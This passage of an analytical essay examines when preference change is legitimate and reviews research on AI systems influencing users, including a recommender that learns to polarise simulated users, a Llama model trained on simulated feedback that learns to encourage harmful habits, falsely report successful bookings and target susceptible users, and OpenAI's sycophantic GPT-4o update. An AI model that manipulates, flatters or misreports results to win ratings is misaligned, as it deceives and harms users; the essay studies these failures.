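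In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed an idealised standard for a superintelligent AI, which should aim for what humanity as a whole would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these wishes only where they converge. Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A, as he asked, would not get him the diamond.

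The diamond example shows why idealisation is attractive. The man asks for something he doesn't want because he is missing one fact, and anyone who knows that fact can predict what he would say if he learned it. We can therefore be confident of his ideal self's answer even if that self never exists. The same is true of a man who approves of a herbal remedy until he hears about its effect on his heart medicine.

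It is harder to say what an ideal self would prefer when the choice is transformative. To judge between life as a parent and life without children, the ideal self should know both from experience. But if Paul is right, living one of these lives changes how a person values the other. Someone who had been a parent and then returned to a childless life would miss the child, so their experience would differ from an ordinary childless life. If we erased the memory of parenthood, the judge would no longer know both lives. It is unclear whether anyone could know everything this judge needs to know from a single point of view.

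Idealising can also leave a disagreement unresolved. Suppose we give the recruit all the facts and unlimited time to think, once as she was before she met the sect and once as she is now. If the two versions reach the same verdict, we have good reason to trust it. If one still prefers independence and the other obedience, we again have to choose between an earlier and a later self. Yudkowsky's AI would not act on wishes that fail to converge, but in one person's life, not acting may amount to allowing whatever would have happened anyway.

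We also need to know what counts as thinking clearly. Parfit considers a man who knows all the facts and still prefers the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. If we rule him out by saying that nobody thinking clearly could want that, our definition of clear thinking already contains a judgment about which desires are acceptable. Parfit prefers to say openly that some desires are irrational in themselves.

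Pettigrew finds the same difficulty in an everyday case. A worker who could pay £200 a month into his pension pays only £140, because he cares much less about his retired self than about his present one. The ideal version of him would pay the extra £60 if caring less about the future is irrational, but not if it is permissible. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether it is irrational. Pettigrew thinks we should nearly always use the worker's own conception of rationality, unless it rests on misleading evidence. That respects the worker, but it means a different upbringing could have given him a different ideal self.

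Since nobody can consult the ideal self, somebody has to estimate what it would decide, and people can easily mistake their own opinion for what another person would want if they thought harder. The estimate is safest when it depends on a fact we can tell the person now, because we can then see whether they change their mind.

### Preferences about preferences

People also have views about what they want to want, and we can ask about these without imagining an ideal self. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish she didn't. Her wish is a *meta-preference*, a preference about which preferences to have. The economist David George builds an account of markets on this idea in *Preference Pollution* (2001). If $s$ is smoking and $n$ is not smoking, we can write her situation as

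$$s \succ_1 n \quad \text{and} \quad (n \succ_1 s) \succ_2 (s \succ_1 n)$$

The first part means that she prefers smoking. The second means that she wishes she preferred not to smoke. A change in her preferences is for the better if it brings them closer to the ones she wishes she had, and for the worse if it takes them further away. George argues that markets do badly by this standard because sellers profit from creating desires whether or not people want to have them. The harm to the buyer resembles the harm a factory's smoke does to its neighbours.

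This criterion explains many ordinary judgments without a theory of what is good for people. A smoker who loses her craving has improved by her own standards, and someone who develops a gambling habit he despises has got worse by his. It also allows people to endorse a change before it happens, as students do when they take a music class hoping to love music they can't yet appreciate. Parfit's preferred version of the present-aim theory allows a similar rule, since it may give no weight to desires that people wish they didn't have.

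But meta-preferences can change too. Before he had a child, the man in Ullmann-Margalit's story preferred not to have the preferences of his boring friends. Afterwards he had those preferences and was content to have them. The change was bad by his earlier meta-preference and good by his later one, so we still have to decide which one to trust. The recruit's case is worse, because a sect that teaches people to value obedience will probably also teach them to be glad that they value it.

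We could try to settle such conflicts by asking which meta-preferences the person would prefer to have. But those preferences could conflict too, so we would need another level, and so on without end. Gary Watson raised a related objection in *Free Agency* (1975). A desire about desires is still only a desire, so it isn't clear why it should have authority over the others. A smoker's wish to quit might come from vanity or fear of her mother, and her wish for a cigarette might be more sincere.

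The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had already offered an answer to the regress of desires about desires in 1971. He argued that people can identify so decisively with a desire that no question remains for them about higher levels. This plausibly describes how people stop deliberating. A smoker who has firmly decided to quit doesn't go on to ask whether she wants to want to want to quit. But a convert can be just as decisive, so decisiveness doesn't show that a person was right to stop there.

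Pettigrew accepts that the ends people choose must ultimately rest on something they didn't choose. People who choose some of their ends do so on the basis of others, perhaps including meta-preferences, and the earliest of these come from family, friends, the media and the society around them. Many liberals therefore follow Gerald Dworkin in requiring only that people endorse their ends when they reflect on them and on how they acquired them.

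Asking people to reflect on how they acquired their ends rules out some manipulation. A woman who learns that her new friends were paid to flatter her may stop wanting what they taught her to want. But Pettigrew points out that someone the government nudged into becoming a parent could reflect on the nudge and still endorse the ends it gave him. The recruit could also endorse her new ends if the sect had also changed her view of which methods of persuasion are acceptable.

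## Whether the way a preference changed makes it legitimate

On a *procedural* view, a preference change is legitimate or illegitimate because of how it came about. Two people could acquire the same new preference and be equally happy with it, even though only one of the changes was legitimate. Suppose a recruit is glad she joined a sect, would still be glad if she knew everything about it, and approves of how it persuaded her. Anyone who thinks the sect wronged her can't appeal to her own judgment, but can still object to what the recruiters did.

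This view is attractive to developers because they would only have to decide which ways of influencing people to allow, not whether it is good to love games or obedience.

### The fox and the grapes

A preference can come about badly even if nobody manipulates it. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. By this standard, the fox loses nothing if somebody keeps the grapes from him, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster calls this kind of change in what someone wants *adaptive preference formation*.

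An AI system that controls a person's options could exploit this tendency. The *Overcooked* robot, for example, had a reason to block its partner's plates until she came to enjoy delivering onions, and her enthusiasm would then be sincere.

Adapting to circumstances can't be wrong in itself, though. A dancer with a ruined knee may deliberately take up choreography and come to love it. Elster calls this deliberate adjustment *character planning* and doesn't think it threatens a person's autonomy as the fox's change does. But the dancer and the fox both end up wanting what they can have, so Elster needs to explain the difference.

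Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three possible explanations in Elster's work for the difference between the fox's change and the dancer's, and rejects them all. The first is that the fox's change is purely causal, but the dancer's plans are causes too. The second is that the fox's change is unconscious, but people also get hungry and sleepy without consciously deciding to. The third, more promising, is that the dancer's meta-preferences shape her wants, while a drive shapes the fox's. Colburn objects with the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient wants. If her wants changed to match that wish, she would hardly be more autonomous.

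Colburn's own explanation is *covert influence*, an influence that explains a person's preference but that the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes are sour if he realised that he believes it only because he can't reach them, but the dancer can say exactly why she took up choreography. This suggests the practical test of telling people how they acquired a preference and seeing whether they keep it.

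The philosopher Donald Bruckner doubts that a preference is faulty just because its cause is hidden. In 2009 he argued that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth acting on, and that people can tell these from the bad ones by appraising their own preferences. In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), he discusses a woman who learns what really caused her preference for ice cream and keeps it anyway. He suspects that Colburn's treatment of such cases confuses what causes a preference with what justifies it.

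Bruckner seems right that a hidden cause isn't enough to discredit a preference, since most people can't say why they like the music they like. He would ask people to reflect on both their preferences and how they came to have them. But this makes their approval decisive again, and the recruit approves of both. Colburn's account lets us condemn the sect without her agreement, but only if its methods depend on her not noticing them.

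### What counts as manipulation

Most people would say that the sect manipulated her, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), sorts most accounts into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Three possible definitions of manipulation cover either too little or too much. If manipulation has to bypass a person's reasoning completely, as a subliminal message that made people buy a drink would, then hardly any real influence counts, and guilt trips and exaggeration certainly don't. A popular alternative is to call an influence manipulative if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which are hard to miss but are commonly called manipulative. Counting every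 influence other than rational argument includes too much. A frightening picture on a cigarette packet may tell a smoker nothing new, and a smart suit tells an employer little about what a candidate is like day to day, yet neither is obviously manipulation.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something that hardly matters. A chatbot that kept mentioning a tiny risk until the user could think of nothing else would be manipulating them. Some defenders of the account say that the influencer must regard the state as faulty, a condition that is hard to apply to a language model. Others say the state only has to be faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of it.

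Nagging and emotional blackmail work by making it unpleasant to refuse, though not so unpleasant that we would call it coercion, and they may involve no trickery. Noggle takes an example from the bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if her patient doesn't take a drug. He isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her.

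Noggle himself proposes that trickery and pressure are both ways of getting people to make mistakes. Someone who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of acting against her better judgment. Others doubt that any definition will cover every case. Shlomo Cohen, for example, thinks influences are more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features of manipulation they have, with no sharp boundary.

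*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) breaks the question down into incentive (whether training rewards a system for changing people), intent (whether the system acts in order to change them), covertness (whether it hides the influence) and harm (whether the person is worse off). A system can meet some of these criteria and not others. For example, an AI tutor rewarded for its ratings in June has an incentive to change what its students enjoy, but it could do so openly and to their benefit.

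A chatbot can't avoid influencing its users, but that doesn't justify training it to choose replies for their effect on how users judge it. Defenders of nudges point out that doctors can't avoid influencing patients either, because they have to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, or put one of them first. Noggle answers with the example of a man in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. The man takes the opportunity to bump a rival for a job out of the door, to make him late for his interview. The crowding doesn't excuse him, even though he was bound to bump into someone.

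Even a perfect definition of manipulation wouldn't fully settle which changes are legitimate, because manipulation may sometimes be justified. Noggle imagines a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. If a friend used a manipulative tactic to stop her, the manipulation would plausibly not be wrong on balance, although an honest method would have been better.

### Growing into a new value

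These accounts describe bad influence, but a procedural view also needs an account of good change. The philosopher Agnes Callard studies *aspiration*, in which people work towards values they don't yet fully hold. A student who finds opera dull might keep listening because she suspects there is something in it she can't yet appreciate. Callard says such people act on *proleptic reasons*, which rest on a partial grasp of a value they hope to understand better.

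Aspiration can avoid the choice between an earlier and a later self. The student already has some sense of the value she is trying to acquire, so she doesn't jump from one set of values to another. If she comes to love opera, her later judgment completes what her earlier self began.

However, the recruit may also have sensed something valuable in obedience and worked hard to feel it. Aspiration leaves out many changes that nobody would object to, such as when a man who never wanted a dog inherits one and comes to adore it.

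Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, draws on Callard but puts more weight on control. She asks how much people determined the change themselves, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. She borrows "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions, and applies it to the process of change, regardless of the values that result.

Ammann gives three examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert, suspects that he is missing something, and listens attentively for weeks until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommender system keeps showing them, and after a few weeks they are obsessed. Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate and Elsa's largely illegitimate. She thinks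 Finley's has aspects of both. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley hadn't set out to discover anything, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use.

Her workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, concludes from this view that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. Charlie's therapy chatbot could prevent legitimate change by encouraging the unhealthy ways of thinking he started with, if he would otherwise have come to question them.

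Ammann's emphasis on being able to stop seems too strong for some cases. A couple who decide to have a child can't reverse that decision after the birth, but this doesn't make their new devotion to the child illegitimate. Beginning freely may not be enough to distinguish their case from Elsa's, since she may also have gone to her first few meetings freely. Ammann offers her account as a starting point, and it doesn't yet explain how much control people need at each stage.

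### Harder cases

The accounts agree about cults but differ on cases closer to what AI systems do every day. For example, a chatbot tells a user only true things about electric cars but leaves out whatever would put her off. Someone using a language app practises a little every evening until she feels uneasy if she misses one. A man afraid to leave his house refuses for weeks to try the short walk his therapist suggests, then agrees and is later grateful. A recommender system makes its users angrier about politics, although nobody at the company intended this.

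| | Is the influence hidden? | Is it trickery? | Is it pressure? | Can the person steer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected facts | The omissions are | Yes, if her overall picture is misleading | No | Only if she thinks to ask for the other side |
| Evening habit | Each step is open, but she may not notice the drift | Not if the app is honest | Yes, if it pesters her | Perhaps less each week |
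| Resisted therapy | Not if the therapist explains the method | Not if the therapist is honest | Yes, if the therapist plays on his wish to please | Yes, if he can refuse and leave |
| Unintended anger | Probably | Yes, if trickery needs no intent | No | Only if users notice |

Noggle notes that even a nudge that only provides information might manipulate people through the choice of what to include. But every answer leaves something out, so omission alone can't make an answer manipulative. The reason for the omission matters more. A user has no complaint if a chatbot leaves out a car's winter range because she lives somewhere warm. She does have one if training taught the chatbot to leave it out because users who hear about the range give lower ratings. The chatbot then gets higher ratings by withholding information that would change them. This case is at least easy to test, because we can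 give her the missing facts and see whether she changes her mind.

Whether the language app passes Ammann's test depends on when we apply it. The user can stop easily in the first week, but by the tenth it takes effort, so the test has to consider the whole process. Difficulty stopping doesn't show that anything went wrong, though, since people who have run every morning for years also find it hard to stop. Colburn's test may be more useful. The user might delete the app if she learned that it timed its reminders for moments when she felt lonely, but she would probably carry on if she learned only that repetition forms habits.

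The therapy case is difficult because the patient said no. The therapist was using rational persuasion if she explained again how avoiding things keeps anxiety going, but she was behaving like the doctor with the drug if she let him see that she was disappointed in him. What he agreed to at the start also matters. In a footnote, Colburn allows that someone who can't change by his own efforts may openly decide to let an expert use covert methods on him. A patient who began by asking the therapist not to let him give up has done something similar, but one whose family forced him to attend has not. On a strictly procedural view, that patient's later gratitude can't make up for the missing agreement.

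We may still want to discount a refusal that comes from the illness, as most people would discount the drowsy driver's objection to the alarm. But then we have to decide which of the patient's states to trust, and we can't determine that from the procedure.

In the recommender case, accounts that require intent imply that no manipulation took place. Noggle describes an algorithm that tries versions of a platform's design and keeps whatever increases the behaviour it targets. It could easily settle on features we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say technology can manipulate people only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as influencing people without regard for whether the method shows them reasons, which a machine could also do. Another option is to blame designers who didn't take enough care.

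Intent may not matter much when judging the preference change itself. The fox's preference formed in a bad way even though no one manipulated it, and the users' new anger isn't better founded just because nobody planned it. But a lack of intent doesn't make an influence suspect either, since friends often pick up each other's tastes without meaning to.

### When answers change on their own

People also change their answers when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often this happens by asking members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including years of life gained from the transplant, number of dependent children, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes.

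Each session contained 60 of these decisions. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't remember them. Participants completed up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. The researchers analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated question about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were more evenly divided. They also tended to be less consistent on questions that were difficult by their own standards.

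The researchers then fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight they gave each fact. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and time. To look for different kinds of change, the researchers divided participants at the median by how stable their answers were and again by how stable their models were:

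| Answers | Models | People | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied increasingly on the facts that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but they began by using more of the facts |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Very little, as they kept using many facts |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The estimated weights of the facts shifted considerably |

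These differences affected how well AI models could predict people's choices. Bradley-Terry-type models trained separately on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable in both respects than for the group that was stable in both. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, but that model did worse than the personal models for every group. For the group that was unstable in both respects, the personal models also became less accurate as people made more decisions after the training data was collected. This trend was clear for models trained on three of the four sessions tested.

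Keswani and colleagues point out that the same pattern of answers can have a good or a bad explanation. Someone who comes to decide mainly by years of life gained may have worked out what matters to her, or she may be tired of reading eight facts. An AI system should follow her later answers if she has been reflecting, but probably her earlier ones if she is tired. Someone whose answers keep varying may not have formed a view yet, or may prefer to think through each case in full.

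It is also hard to tell how much of the apparent change was real. The measure of how far a person's weights shifted adds up the squared changes from one session to the next, so it can never fall, and random answers would also make it rise. The growing prediction errors are better evidence of real change, because random answering could make them grow only if people became more careless over time.

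The participants were laypeople judging hypothetical cases over a couple of weeks at most, so the results don't show how much people change over months or when they face real decisions. But they do mean that if users' ratings shift after they start talking to a chatbot, we can't assume the chatbot caused the whole shift.

### What the ratings leave out

A user who rates the same kind of reply 2 in March and 5 in April may have learned something, fallen for flattery or simply got used to the chatbot. The two ratings don't tell us which. Let $D$ be all her ratings, and let $h$ be the history of how her evaluations changed. If her ratings depend only on the reply and her cognitive state when she gives them, then for any given series of replies:

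$$P(D \mid \theta_0, \dots, \theta_T, h) = P(D \mid \theta_0, \dots, \theta_T)$$

An honest tutor and a flatterer could lead a rater through the same sequence of evaluations. Her ratings would then be equally probable under both histories. With more ratings we could measure the change more precisely, but even unlimited ratings wouldn't let us determine whether the tutor or the flatterer had caused it.

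To apply a procedural test, we would need to know what the system said, whether that was true, and what the system left out. We would also need to know whether the user understood how the system was affecting her and whether she could have stopped. Someone reading the transcript can check a chatbot's claims and spot some omissions, but can't see what the user noticed.

We could ask the rater why her preference changed, and Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. But she would leave a covert influence out of her explanation because she wouldn't be aware of it. We could avoid this problem by telling her about the influence and asking her to rate the reply again, but someone would have to discover the influence first.

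### Norms for the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for alignment. They argue that when a person's preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what it means to align a system with that person. They would instead align each system with norms suited to its social role, so an AI assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant. They think everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these norms. They expect there to be many AI systems with different norms, because people use AI for different purposes.

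The formal comparison of Bob and Diana left out roles. Their scores were identical, but a personal trainer's job is to get tired people moving, while few people would agree that a system's job should be to convert them to conspiracy theories. Norms can also govern methods. We might allow an AI tutor to try to change what a student enjoys, as long as it tells her so and doesn't lie to her. An auditor could check much of this from transcripts without deciding whether the student ought to enjoy mathematics.

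However, the people who write such norms still have to answer the questions on which the procedural accounts disagree, such as whether a good assistant may encourage habits and how long a therapy chatbot may persist after a patient refuses. If they simply forbid manipulation, they have to say what counts as manipulation.

The norms of a role can also be wrong. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, and a psychiatrist who tried to change a patient's sexuality could see this as part of the job. Requiring the agreement of everyone affected would have given patients a say, but some had learned from the people around them to want the treatment.

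AI systems could distort this agreement too. By the time anyone asks the public how chatbots should be allowed to influence people, millions may have spent years talking to them. If users have come to enjoy flattery, they may agree to a norm that permits it. Before relying on their agreement, we would have to ask whether that preference came about legitimately.

A defender of role-based norms could reply that every society faces this problem. Citizens who vote on what schools should teach were once pupils, and we don't dismiss their votes because of that. Public norms also have an advantage over a reward model, because people, including those who have never used the system, can read them, argue about them and change them. This is a good reason to prefer role-based norms to a sum of ratings. But it supports them only as a fair way to decide which changes are legitimate, and the people who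 set the norms still have to make that decision.

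## Evidence that training on feedback influences users

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should apologise to her sister after a quarrel, and the chatbot assures her that she did nothing wrong. She gives the reply a thumbs-up and doesn't apologise. Someone might cite her as evidence that training on feedback influences users, but that phrase covers four separate claims:

- Training rewards influence: a system gets higher scores if it influences the people who use it.
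- Systems learn to influence: training makes a system influence people more than it did before.
- People's answers change: after using a system, people rate, believe or choose differently.
- People's lasting preferences change: they still want different things long after the conversation.

Her story doesn't establish any of them. The chatbot may have exploited a liking for agreement that she already had. Its developers may never train on her rating. She may have made up her mind before she asked, and she may phone her sister next week anyway.

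### Whether ratings reward influence

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used a language model to find conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't truly their own, or act against their own values. They call this *disempowerment potential* because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or whether the conversation did any harm. The potential is severe if, for example, the chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot (false beliefs) or a user says he trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance (value judgments that aren't his own).

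In all three categories, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to rated conversations in general. The pattern held across topics, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate relationship advice more generously than computer code.

But the users chose what to ask and whether to leave a rating. Anthropic notes in its summary of the research that these patterns most often involve people who repeatedly ask Claude for guidance on personal and emotionally charged decisions. These people may give generous ratings to any chatbot that engages with them. Sharma and colleagues couldn't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

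*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports experiments that compared people who received advice about conflicts from a sycophantic model with people who received it from a non-sycophantic one. In two of its studies, participants rated the sycophantic model's responses as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return to it. Training on such ratings would reward sycophancy.

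Training on the higher ratings wouldn't necessarily reward influence. As with flattery, the ratings could reflect either a taste the participants already had or a mood that the agreement produced. Researchers could test this by asking participants afterwards to rate an unrelated reply from another system. If people who had used the sycophantic model rated that reply higher than other participants did, the conversation must have changed how they judge.

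The reward model that developers train on may favour different replies from those users prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large sets of these samples. The larger the set, the more strongly this procedure favours whatever the reward model rewards.

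The share of disempowering replies stayed roughly the same. This reward model therefore didn't encourage such replies much, but it didn't prevent them either. The result is approximate, because the language model that classified the replies was inconsistent. It sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version ended with a phrase such as "but you know best".

### What a recommender learns from simulated users

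Researchers have to train a system to find out whether it learns to influence people, and training it on real people could harm them. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead simulated a system that recommends 30 political articles in a row. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the system earns one point per click.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, each with a probability of clicking on each kind of article. The "strong left" user starts with a probability of 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the other kinds. They also programmed the users to become polarised. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles rises, up to a limit of 0.75.

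Showing people articles they dislike can therefore increase total clicks. If the strong-left user sees only left-wing articles, the system gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. It could instead start with ten right-wing articles, which bring one click on average. If these raise the probability of clicking on left-wing articles to 0.75, the remaining 20 articles, all left-wing, bring 15 clicks on average, for a total of 16. Starting with the ten right-wing articles increases total clicks if it raises that probability above 0.55.

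Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the system with *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the run learning what they liked. It then showed mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mostly left-wing articles after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on users it hadn't been trained on. The centrist user mostly got centrist articles, because the programmed polarisation offered no extra reward with that user.

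The experiment shows that an ordinary algorithm can discover a strategy for influencing users that nobody described to it. But a simpler policy, which recommended ten articles at random and then stayed with the most successful source, got a similar number of clicks. It also polarised users slightly, because some of its random choices came from the opposing side.

The experiment provides no evidence about how real people change, because a rule in the simulation made its users polarised. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research by Christopher Bail and others, which found that seeing opposing views on social media could increase polarisation. They heavily simplified this effect, since they only wanted to test whether the system would exploit it.

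### What a chatbot learns from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test with conversations. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training. Another language model, in most settings a copy of the same Llama model, played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the model to produce more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, then repeated the process with new conversations.

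They created about 130,000 opening situations in four settings:

| Setting | Why users gave high ratings to bad replies | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | They wanted support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Help with bookings | They couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and disliked hearing about errors | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or discourage the user from booking |
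| Advice about trying something risky | If they tried it, they enjoyed it and rated later replies higher | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | They liked agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one example, a simulated pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called this plan clever and advised her on how to avoid detection. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

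Every simulated user in these runs rewarded bad replies, but many real people who ask a chatbot about their gambling would prefer a hard truth to encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users were susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while still giving the others appropriate advice. This brought higher ratings than treating everyone the same way would have, because only the susceptible users rated such encouragement highly.

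Selecting only the best-rated conversations can also magnify a minority's effect on training. If 2% of users were susceptible, they would account for 32 out of 1,600 conversations. Selecting the top sixteenth would leave 100 conversations, and if all 32 were among them, that 2% of users would supply 32% of the positive examples.

The model can target a minority only if it can recognise them. Let $q$ be the probability that a user is susceptible, given everything the model has observed. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by $g$ points if the user is susceptible and lowers it by $l$ points otherwise. The harmful reply has the higher expected rating when

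$$q\,g > (1-q)\,l$$

If $g$ and $l$ are equal, a harmful reply raises expected reward only when $q$ is above one half. When 2% of users are susceptible, there are 49 other users for each susceptible one, so a clue must be more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the others to bring $q$ above one half.

The 2% experiment provided a clue of roughly this strength. Each user had a profile, like the memory some chatbots keep about people. The researchers had asked for profiles implying that susceptible users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

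Williams and colleagues also tried other clues, this time with half the users susceptible. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who liked red, and it learned this faster than when the profiles described gullibility. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

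In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model could identify susceptible users only from how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others. If only 2% of users had been susceptible, harmful behavior at these rates would probably have lost more reward from the other users than it gained from the susceptible ones. The experiments therefore don't show that a model would target a very small minority without a strong clue, though a chatbot that remembers its users may have one.

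Standard tests didn't reliably detect the behaviour. Even when every user in training was susceptible, the models often scored about the same as before on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language. With 2% susceptible, their scores were no different from before. Adding ordinary safety examples to the therapy training had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead tried to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

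Williams and colleagues saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour when they optimised over as many as ten steps instead of one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so it is only weak evidence against the expectation that a longer planning horizon makes influence more rewarding.

Williams and colleagues call what their models learned *feedback gaming* and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes in users, such as changes in their values. The first term seems right for the political questions, where users liked agreement from the start. The setting about risky advice is closer to tampering, because the model's reply affected what the user did, which then raised the user's later ratings. However, the researchers wrote this sequence into the simulation, and they acknowledge that it is unrealistic.

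For evidence from real people, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which found that RLHF can teach language models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions are correct. This changed the evaluators' judgment of the answers, but not necessarily what they valued.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has also reported a case from ordinary use. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version's responses not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its short account *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published soon afterwards, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

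OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable replies.

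OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't report training the same model with and without the new signal, which would have shown how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings. The explanation is still plausible because it comes from people who knew how they had trained the model, and it fits the higher ratings that Cheng and colleagues found for sycophantic replies.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. User ratings had therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. A fault that raises user ratings is hard to detect with a test that relies on them.

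OpenAI also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Memory could give a model the kind of clue that Williams and colleagues put in their profiles, but neither account reports that GPT-4o singled out susceptible users.

The incident is good evidence that a deployed system became more sycophantic after training that included users' ratings. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but its accounts of the incident contain no measurements of whether anyone's beliefs or decisions changed, so the incident is poor evidence about the effects on users.

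### Whether people's answers change

Cheng and colleagues found that people who had used the sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict than people who had used the other model. The researchers conclude that the effect could reach anyone, not just people who are vulnerable or inexperienced with technology.

The comparison between models matters because people's answers vary even when nobody is trying to influence them, as Keswani and colleagues found when they asked about kidney patients. This variation should affect both groups in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so it can't easily explain a difference between them.

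It is less clear what the sycophantic model changed. Someone who decides not to phone her sister may care less about the relationship than before, or she may care just as much but now believe that her sister should apologise. An exploratory analysis fits the second explanation slightly better. The sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view (p < 0.001 for each), so participants may have wanted the same things as before but had less reason to see the other side. The study measured participants' stated willingness to repair the conflict, and people don't always do what they say they will.

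*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) addresses that last problem by giving participants decisions with real stakes. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and extend tests that Google published for its Gemini 3 Pro model. The paper separately measures *propensity*, which is how readily a model uses manipulative tactics, and *efficacy*, which is how much those tactics change people's beliefs and behaviour. A model could be high on one and low on the other.

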